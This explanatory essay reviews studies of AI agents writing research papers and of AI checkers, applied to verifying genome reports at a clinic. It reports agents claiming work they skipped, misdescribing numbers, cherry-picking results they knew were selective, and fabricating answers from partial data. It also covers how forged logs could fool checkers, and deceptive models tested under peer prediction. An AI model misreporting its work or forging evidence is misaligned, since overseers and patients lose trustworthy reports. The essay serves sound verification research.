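*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for scientific papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, mostly their own, and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One scientist wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its output became useless.

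Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, plenty of computing power and internet access. It had no time limit. When it stopped, the researchers restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. It had to submit its code and logs with its paper.

An AI judge then graded each submission against lists of questions. One list, the integrity rubric, covered anything that would make a paper untrustworthy regardless of its results. It required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry, the method described to match the code, and the agent to claim only work it had done. The agents' instructions stated these rules. The other questions covered whether the submission was complete and whether it met the scientist's standard.

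No paper met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check.

| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Share of integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% |
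| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% |

The pass counts make the better agents look worse than they are. To pass, a paper had to meet all of its integrity criteria, about 18 on average, so an agent that met each one 90% of the time would produce a clean paper only about 15% of the time. This strict standard doesn't explain the other six agents' failures, since none of their papers met even 90% of the criteria.

The agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the papers, or roughly 14 hours each, and the judge took about 63 hours to grade them, or roughly 28 minutes each. Checking work against its records can take far less time than doing it. But the judge needed a separate list of questions for each problem, and the scientists made 112 corrections to the draft instructions and lists. A clinic would also need an expert to write the questions, though only once for each type of report.

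### What the papers got wrong

The most common failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. Many papers failed in more than one way. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) went back through the judge's explanations. In one paper, the agent claimed 400 passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320. In another, it claimed ten repetitions of an experiment it had run nine times. In both examples, the agent had done something close to what it described.

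Lee and colleagues also read the full histories of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check of its own work. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but gave it the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run.

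A clinic could make the same mistake by accepting an agent's own certificate of completion. It should instead compare the log with the steps it listed in the contract.

### A judge that was also a contestant

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which had written 15 of the papers itself and came first. Lee and colleagues checked it in two ways.

The scientists first assessed anonymous papers by three other models. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comments were criticisms, and a judge that failed everything would probably have agreed with them too. The judge also agreed with 83% of the weaknesses that the lists covered and that the scientists would have raised as journal reviewers. None of the scientists' questions was specifically about integrity.

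The second check tested consistency by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 69.2%. This doesn't rule out favouritism, because a biased judge can also be consistent.

In a more telling test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Claude Opus 5.5 is made by Anthropic, but it too found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents. Those papers failed 1.3% of its integrity criteria, compared with 8.1% for papers by Anthropic's agents. Favouritism therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's lead.

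The exact number of failures depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 7 of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 of the 6 that Astra had passed. If Opus had overturned Astra's verdicts at the same rates across all 135 papers, about 84 would still have failed.

### Real numbers with the wrong description

When a number contradicts the evidence, the agent may have invented it or wrongly described a real result. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings rather than results, 158 traced to the right source, and 53 had no proper support. But 47 of those 53 appeared in the agent's files as results for something else. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were results for something else.

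| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| The new method's accuracy score, 0.9992 | The score of the older method it was meant to beat |
| An error of 0.045 | The spread of the errors in a different experiment |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | 1.57 seconds on a timer |

The remaining six numbers appeared nowhere in the files. Some came from earlier literature, and others may have come from calculations the agent never saved, so their absence doesn't prove that the agent invented them.

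Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number is almost useless as a test here, because 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed. An agent's files contain so many results that nearly any number of a few digits will appear somewhere in them.

The same problem affects genome reports. If a provider adapts patient A's report for patient B, the report contains real findings, and the provider's files contain the evidence for them. The checker has to ask whether each finding came from patient B's genome, because patient A's findings will pass a check that only looks for them in the files.

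Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the source of a number in a paper. It finds entries in the files with a matching value, then compares their labels with the words around the number in the paper. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and the program certified the claim because an output file held 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the program rejected it because the best match was a configuration setting. The program also repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the reported number only if it scores better than all of them.

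Of the 85 claims that the program certified, people judged 78 to be traceable. But the program missed about two-thirds of the traceable numbers, and in the final test more than half of the claims it left uncertified were supported. A clinic could use such a program to reduce the number of findings that a person has to check, but it shouldn't penalise a provider for an uncertified finding. A language model given the same job found nearly all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misdescribed ones. In the final comparison, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the program accepted were traceable.

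These results don't show that agents rarely invent work, because the researchers checked only decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation. They left out whole numbers because most of those are counts or dates. Their sample would therefore miss a claim to have run ten repetitions instead of nine, although agents that overstate how much work they finished are likely to do so in whole numbers. Finding a number in the files also doesn't prove that the agent misdescribed it by accident. Crediting a new method with the older method's score could be a mistake, but it also makes the paper look better.

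### Totals computed from half the data

An agent's answer can be wrong even when its report matches the log, because the agent never received all the data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied this by giving four agents 30 tasks with known answers, involving files, databases and web requests. They recorded 2,100 runs in which they had set a tool to fail. Some tools returned an error message, while others returned part of the data with no sign that anything was missing.

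| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or an admission of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| "Permission denied" | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Average over all nine faults | 46% | 17% | 37% |

In one run, an agent was asked for total revenue but received only half of the rows. It reported $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. The 38% probably understates the problem, because this fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

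Kaynar and colleagues then changed only what the broken tool returned. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and 16% when it returned a refusal. Unlike an error message, a shortened table gives the agent no sign that something is wrong, because it looks like an ordinary table.

Telling the agents never to invent values helped only when they could see the problem. It reduced wrong answers from 17% to 14% overall, but with partial data the rate stayed about the same (38% before, 40% after). Stopping the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted raised that rate to 52%.

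Supervision by a stronger model, aided by a program that compared the agents' answers with the tools' output, also did little to prevent wrong answers when data was partial. Wrong answers fell from 17% to 11% across all faults, but only from 38% to 32% with partial data. The $32,000 total was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received, so it would pass any comparison with the log.

The paper counts such answers as fabrications, which is too broad a use of the word. The agent that reported $32,000 did the sum correctly but trusted a faulty tool. By the definition used for genome reports, this was genuine work with a wrong result. The agent was at fault for not checking for missing data.

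The agents were also far from the best available. Two were versions of Llama 3.1, an old model, and a third was the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The fourth and most reliable, DeepSeek V4, gave wrong answers in 5.5% of all runs but in 27% of runs with partial data.

In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, acribbs reports that every model tested declined to answer questions that the evidence couldn't settle. But when genome-analysis software had faults that nobody could have fixed, the same models routinely "repaired" them instead of stopping the analysis.

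Suppose a tool reads only the first half of a patient's variant file. These files usually list variants in order of chromosome, and chromosomes 1 to 8 contain about half of our DNA. The agent would never see BRCA1 or BRCA2, two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, because they are on chromosomes 17 and 13. It could honestly report that it found no harmful variants in the data it read. The clinic can catch this without knowing genetics by comparing the number of variants in the file with the number the log shows the software reading.

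### Drug advice from memory, guidelines and rules

An agent can also receive the patient's full data and lack the reference data it needs to interpret them. Corpas and a larger team tested this with 110 cases based on published guidelines that match drugs to patients' genes. Corpas, Iacoangeli and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGenomics*, describe the five arrangements they compared:

- The model answered from the prompt alone.
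- The model also received passages retrieved from the guidelines.
- The model read a "skill", in which experts had set out the guidelines' rules in a fixed, structured form.
- An ordinary program applied the same rules.
- The model received the correct answer, as a control.

The later version of the study covered eight models and 13,200 attempted evaluations, according to *What Is Agentic Genomics?*, Corpas's summary of the work. Accuracy depended more on the form of the rules than on which model applied them. The structured rules gave high accuracy whether a model or a program applied them. Accuracy was lower with the retrieved guideline text, which also made potentially fatal errors more common in cases where a patient must not take a drug at all.

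The likely reason is that guidelines are written for doctors, who read a whole document and know which parts matter. A single page may give advice for several types of patient, along with exceptions and background. A model given a few passages has to work out anew for every case which sentence applies to the patient. With structured rules, experts have done that work once and checked it, so the model only has to find the line for the patient's gene versions.

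The advice was no more accurate when a program applied the rules than when a model did. But the program gave the same answer every time, flagged the cases it couldn't answer, and made any error easy to trace to a single step, all of which help a clinic that has to check the work later.

The choice of model mattered more at an earlier step, when the agent had to work out which named version of a gene the patient carried. A reference table lists the combination of variants that corresponds to each version. Without the table, the strongest model gave an answer for 93.4% of inputs but was correct on only 39.6% of them. With the table, it was correct on 96.7%.

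The model without the table had read the patient's variants, so it was not reusing a template. But more than half of its answers were wrong, and it rarely declined to answer. A doctor could not have told from the finished report whether the model had used the table, but a log of the files it opened would have shown this immediately.

The study used invented patients with standard combinations of genes, so real cases may be harder. Its summary says the results fall short of full clinical validation. Corpas, who maintains the skill library ClawBio, also has an interest in the conclusion that skills matter more than better models.

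### What a log can distinguish

The clinic should respond differently to each of these cases. A provider that deliberately sends templates should lose its fee and pay a penalty. An agent that carelessly claims a step it skipped needs closer supervision. A provider that does all the work but misjudges a difficult variant has earned its fee. The table shows what a complete and honest log would contain in each case.

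| What happened | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The provider adapted a template | No command read this patient's variants, or the findings came from another patient's file |
| The agent claimed a step it had skipped | The step is missing |
| The agent misdescribed a real result | The result appears under a different label |
| The agent worked from partial data | The software read fewer variants than the file contains |
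| The agent relied on memory | The agent never opened the reference table |
| The agent misjudged a variant | Every step is there, and nothing looks wrong |

A log can show whether the agent did the work, and often where an honest error began. In a geochemistry example from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a simulator and then chose from several answers. One agent's calculation was sound and its file held the right value, but it then cut off some of the digits and picked the wrong option.

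A log is much less useful for judging intent. Suppose patient B's report contains a paragraph about patient A. The provider may have pasted it in to save money, or a caching error may have inserted it because the two requests were similar. The log could look the same in both cases.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals what its report leaves out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another test, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many almost identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. But a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so a transcript without such an admission is only weak evidence that the agent didn't do the same.

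A pattern of errors across many orders may be better evidence than a single error. Careless errors should sometimes add to the provider's work and sometimes reduce it. If they nearly always reduce it, and happen more often when the provider is busy, they probably aren't accidents.

The clinic can make payment depend on whether the log shows the required steps, without having to establish why any are missing. This deters both deliberate and careless omissions.

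The contract should say that a missing log counts as missing work, because the clinic often won't be able to tell whether unlogged work was done. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked some of the files or records that the instructions required, and an agent that didn't save a result may still have computed it.

### What a forged log would do

The agents in *Into the Unknown* kept their records in folders they could edit. A dishonest agent could have invented a result, written it into a log and copied it into its paper. It would have scored higher on whether the paper's numbers trace to the logs than an agent that ran real experiments but copied a number from the wrong line.

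The 85 papers whose numbers contradicted their own evidence look more like the result of carelessness than planned deceit, because a careful forger would have made the numbers agree. For the same reason, passing the check doesn't rule out forgery. Forgery could become more common if clinics start to pay for matching logs, or if developers train agents to produce them.

The best protection is a log that the agent can't edit. The clinic can run the agent on its own computers and record every command there, or ask for proof that the log is authentic, such as a signed hardware report.

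If the clinic can do neither, it can rerun some of the ordinary programs in the log and compare the outputs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* reran all 11,007 of its agents' simulator calls. The clinic could rerun fewer, but a random sample can miss forgeries. If the provider forged the output of 20 commands in a log of 200, rerunning ten at random would expose the forgery about 65% of the time. If the provider forged only one output, the chance would be 5%. The clinic should therefore start by rerunning the commands that produced the report's main findings.

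A provider could run every program on the right file, ignore the output and send the template anyway. The log would be genuine, so rerunning the commands wouldn't expose the problem. To catch it, the checker has to compare the report with the output in the log. If the software listed twelve variants for review and the report mentions none of them, the provider should have to show who reviewed them and why they were left out.

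## Tests of AI systems as checkers

A complete log records what an agent did, but someone still has to compare it with the report and judge the rest of the work. An AI system could do this in minutes, but the clinic needs a way to tell whether its verdicts are right. Researchers test AI checkers on work whose faults they already know. Much of the recent evidence comes from economics, psychology and banking, and may not fully apply to genomics.

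### Finding known errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) faced the clinic's problem on a large scale. Between January and April 2026, their project used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of government policies, more than they could afford to have skilled people review. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, they listed types of errors and measured the recall of AI checkers, which is the share of known errors that a checker finds.

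The first reasoning models caught around 30% of errors. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models caught five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The lowest price for catching half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall applies only to papers with a single error, and recall fell when a paper had several. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, so a checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall. The researchers therefore measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, by having a human expert judge the flags. They did this for Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, but not for the model that reached 99%. The checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

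Results depend heavily on how subtle the errors are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found his first batch too easily, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting a sentence that a reader would need. The best of 11 set-ups found 71 of the subtler errors and the worst found 30. Together, the 11 set-ups found 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no set-up flagged the omission.

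A pasted disease section has the same kind of fault, because it leaves out a variant and nothing in the text shows that the variant is missing. An AI checker therefore needs the patient's file and a list of findings to look for, as well as the report.

The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and found about seven planted errors per paper. Some of the other comments probably pointed out real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

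*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for false alarms by including clean copies of papers alongside copies with planted errors. It relies mainly on a panel of three AI models to judge whether a comment describes the planted error. The judges were unanimous in 91.6% of cases, but this is evidence of accuracy only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why real errors may be harder to find

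When a tester changes one number in a paper, the rest of the paper usually contradicts it, which gives the checker a clue. A provider that used the wrong gene list, however, would produce a wrong report with no such contradiction.

The mix of error types may also differ between the test and real reports. Suppose a checker finds 99% of contradictions and 30% of omissions. If nine in ten planted errors are contradictions and the rest are omissions, its recall in the test is about 92%. If real reports contain equal numbers of each, its recall there is about 65%. Litvak spread his errors across a list of categories because nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers.

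*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using mistakes that AI agents had made on their own. The agents attempted 24 tasks for junior investment bankers, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Experts had written about 100 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Two practising bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

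The researchers' checker, Gandalf, opens the finished files and runs its own calculations on a copy of the work. With a cheap model, its verdicts differed from the final human verdict on 9.2% of criteria, slightly more than the 7.9% on which the two bankers had disagreed with each other. Checking all 24 tasks once cost about $10.

Gandalf's accuracy varied with the type of check. It misjudged 4.8% of criteria that required comparing a number with its source, but 15.4% of those that required tracing a value from one part of the work to another. A newer model didn't always score higher. On a measure that combines recall and precision, GPT-5.4 scored 0.892 and the more recent GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.849.

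Human experts wrote the criteria for this test, and the bankers applied them. The researchers chose 24 tasks because their budget for human judging covered no more.

Even expert verdicts can be unreliable. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD students checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own specialties. Unaided, they were right on only 60.8% of claims with hidden known answers, according to the University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*. The researchers therefore used AI models to challenge the experts' labels. This can correct mistakes, but a persuasive model could also lead reviewers to change a correct label.

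Asking experts which review they prefer is easier, but it doesn't show whether a review caught the errors, because an expert can prefer a review that missed an error they missed too. King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of academic articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were which, usually preferred the AI's, as did an AI judge.

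### False alarms and overall scores

Judging by the banking figures, Gandalf caught about 87% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed about 7% of met ones. Those rates are good for a single criterion, but if a provider met all 100 criteria, Gandalf would still wrongly fail about seven, so a clinic that withheld the fee for any failed criterion would almost never pay.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than missed faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

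The spot-check condition shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose two checkers each catch 96.5% of templates, but one rejects 2% of genuine reports and the other rejects 59%. If a provider can save $55 by cheating and risks only the $200 fee, the clinic must check 29% of reports with the first checker or 73% with the second to deter cheating. At those rates, an honest provider would expect to lose about $1 per report to false alarms with the first checker and $87 with the second.

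Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that wrongly passing failed work is the error that matters, because wrongly failing good work only leads to a retry. This may be true for a developer testing software, but a provider that loses its fee because its good work was wrongly failed has a reason to refuse the next job.

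Clinics should also be wary of overall scores. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the papers' scores barely fell. For two of the three models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. A reviewer may quote a wrong number without noticing the error, but either way the score was almost useless for detecting it. Clinics should therefore base payment on specific findings, such as "the report omits this variant", rather than on a mark out of ten.

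### Peer prediction with language models

Direct grading becomes less reliable when the provider is more capable than the checker and tries to deceive it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested whether peer prediction could help.

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, which the paper calls the expert although it can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant was to give the answer it gave. It does this before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it reads is the source, and the one whose answer it predicts is the target. The source's score is

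log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Suppose the predicting model gives the target's answer a 10% chance at first. If reading the source's answer raises this to 40%, the source scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers it to 5%, the source scores about −0.69. It scores zero if the chance stays at 10%. The participants take turns as source and target.

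The paper proves two theorems about these scores. The first is that if all participants and predicting models share the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score.

The second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, as long as they all come independently from the same population of possible beliefs. It also needs two limits, one on how much any answer can change the probability of another and one on how far two models' beliefs can differ. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and predicting models. More precisely, with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by lying, provided that there are at least

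(16(*I* + *L*) ÷ ε) × log((*I* + *L*) ÷ ε + *A* ÷ δ)

of each. Here *I* and *L* are the two limits, on a logarithmic scale, and *A* is the number of possible answers.

The theorem requires about 1,400 participants and 1,400 predicting models when there are three possible answers, *I* and *L* both equal 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Fewer may work in practice, and the experiments used far fewer.

Both theorems assume that each participant already has an answer and decides whether to report it truthfully. They don't cover a provider that never analyses the genome, or two providers that answer from the patient's questionnaire.

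### What the experiments on deception found

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful. They then tried to reverse this with 120,000 pairs of answers, training the model to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

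The answers in those pairs came from four copies of Llama, only one of which had instructions to deceive. The scores therefore came from a group with an honest majority, which a clinic can't assume it will have.

In another experiment, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the predicting model.

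This is probably because a capable model can predict the target's answer without help, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak model relies on the source, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it badly.

This also means peer prediction can fail when the predicting model is strong. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

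| Size of the judging or predicting model (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the differences between them are more informative than their size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, peer prediction favoured wrong answers, while asking the model for a verdict gave the best result in the table. A clinic that can buy a checker as capable as the provider would probably do better to ask it for a verdict.

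Groups of liars are another weakness. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predicting model, deceptive participants outscored honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. A much smaller predicting model gave better results, but they were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Asking whether two reports share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use a simpler version of peer prediction in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* that works with any commercial model. They ask a model whether two texts come from the same source, instead of which is better. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model identifies correctly, plus the share of mismatched pairs it identifies correctly, minus one, so guessing scores zero. A model that gets 80% of the same-source pairs and 70% of the mismatched pairs right scores 0.50.

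The tests covered translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, and used GPT-4o-mini for both kinds of question. For translations and summaries, a pair of faithful texts outscored a pair with one unfaithful text 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordinary judge usually did worse, even though it could see the source. In one case it preferred a summary containing an invented conspiracy theory to one written by a person.

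The method also resisted superficial tampering, such as changing letter case or adding meaningless characters. On a set of summaries, its success rate stayed above 70%. The judge's success rate ranged from 54% to 67% when it was given the source and was about 50% or lower when it wasn't.

On reviews of scientific papers, however, the success rate was only 54%. This is discouraging for genome reports, which also condense a lot of data and require judgement. Robertson and Koyejo also did not test a provider that fills its text with details from the source to make it overlap with other texts. If two genome reports each had a real drug section and a pasted disease section, the drug sections would show that both came from the same patient, even though nobody had reviewed the disease variants.

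### Debate with non-expert judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with longer debates between AI models about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote passages, and software checked that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate.

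The judges in that experiment lacked information, whereas a clinic mainly lacks skill. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024, with weaker models judging debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge hadn't seen. When their only advantage was greater ability, as in mathematics, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debate consistently beat listening to one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

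All these debaters were much weaker than current models, so the experiments are limited evidence of how debate would work now. The experiments still suggest that a clinic should have the debaters argue about things it can look up. Debate also depends on at least one debater noticing the error, which is less likely if both tend to make the same mistakes.

### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

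A clinic might use several AI checkers and trust them when they agree. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers combined, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

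A standard formula shows how correlation has this effect. If *n* equally accurate judges make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.3, eight judges are worth about 2.6, and no number of additional judges could be worth more than 3.3.

Discussing the papers brought the models closer to agreement but didn't remove their shared errors. The researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied panel and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

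The study also used nine AI systems as adjudicators. *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a case in which all nine read reviews written by other AI systems and recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the rejection.

Across the whole test, all nine adjudicators disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and 5.8% when they read human ones. If each had decided by tossing a coin, all nine would have disagreed with the conference only 0.2% of the time. But a conference's decision isn't proof of a paper's quality. When one large conference sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The human reviews had also helped to determine the original decisions,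 so adjudicators who read them were more likely to match those decisions. Part of the gap between 11.2% and 5.8% may therefore not be due to shared errors.

The models may also have remembered some of the papers, which would make a panel look better than it is. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers from an earlier conference by title alone, but only 2 of 30 new submissions.

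A clinic can still find more faults by using several models. In Litvak's test, the systems together found far more than the best one alone. But the combined comments of the eight models in Mueller and colleagues' test missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Some of those weaknesses may have been matters of opinion, but the misses are another reason to doubt that success on planted errors carries over to real ones.

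### Checking reports that every checker passed

When AI checkers agree that a report has no problems, their agreement can be less informative than when they agree that something is wrong. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four AI systems to find financial thresholds in companies' debt agreements. When all four reported a threshold, separate AI readers that went through the full documents found a threshold in 138 of 140 cases. When all four reported none, the readers found a threshold in 16 of 220 cases. The study estimates that all four systems missed the threshold in about one in eight of the documents that had one.

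These errors came mainly from rules that the four systems shared, such as the rule for which passages to read, so replacing one of the models would not have fixed them. Similarly, AI checkers that all receive the same filtered list of variants will miss whatever the filter removed.

A clinic can estimate how much its checkers miss from how little their findings overlap. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers pick out promising papers from 1,000 submissions, and human experts confirm 120 of their choices. Among the confirmed papers that the third reviewer didn't pick, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. If the first two work independently, the number that all three missed is about

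30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150.

If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, the true number of good papers is higher. The panel therefore found at most 44% of the good papers (120 of 270).

The same calculation works for faulty genome reports if an expert confirms the faults the checkers find. But if all the checkers rely on the same filter, the estimate may be far too low. The only direct test is to have a human expert examine a random sample of the reports that every AI checker passed. In the paper's example, reviewing 192 of the 800 submissions that no AI reviewer had picked would measure the share of good ones among them to within five percentage points.
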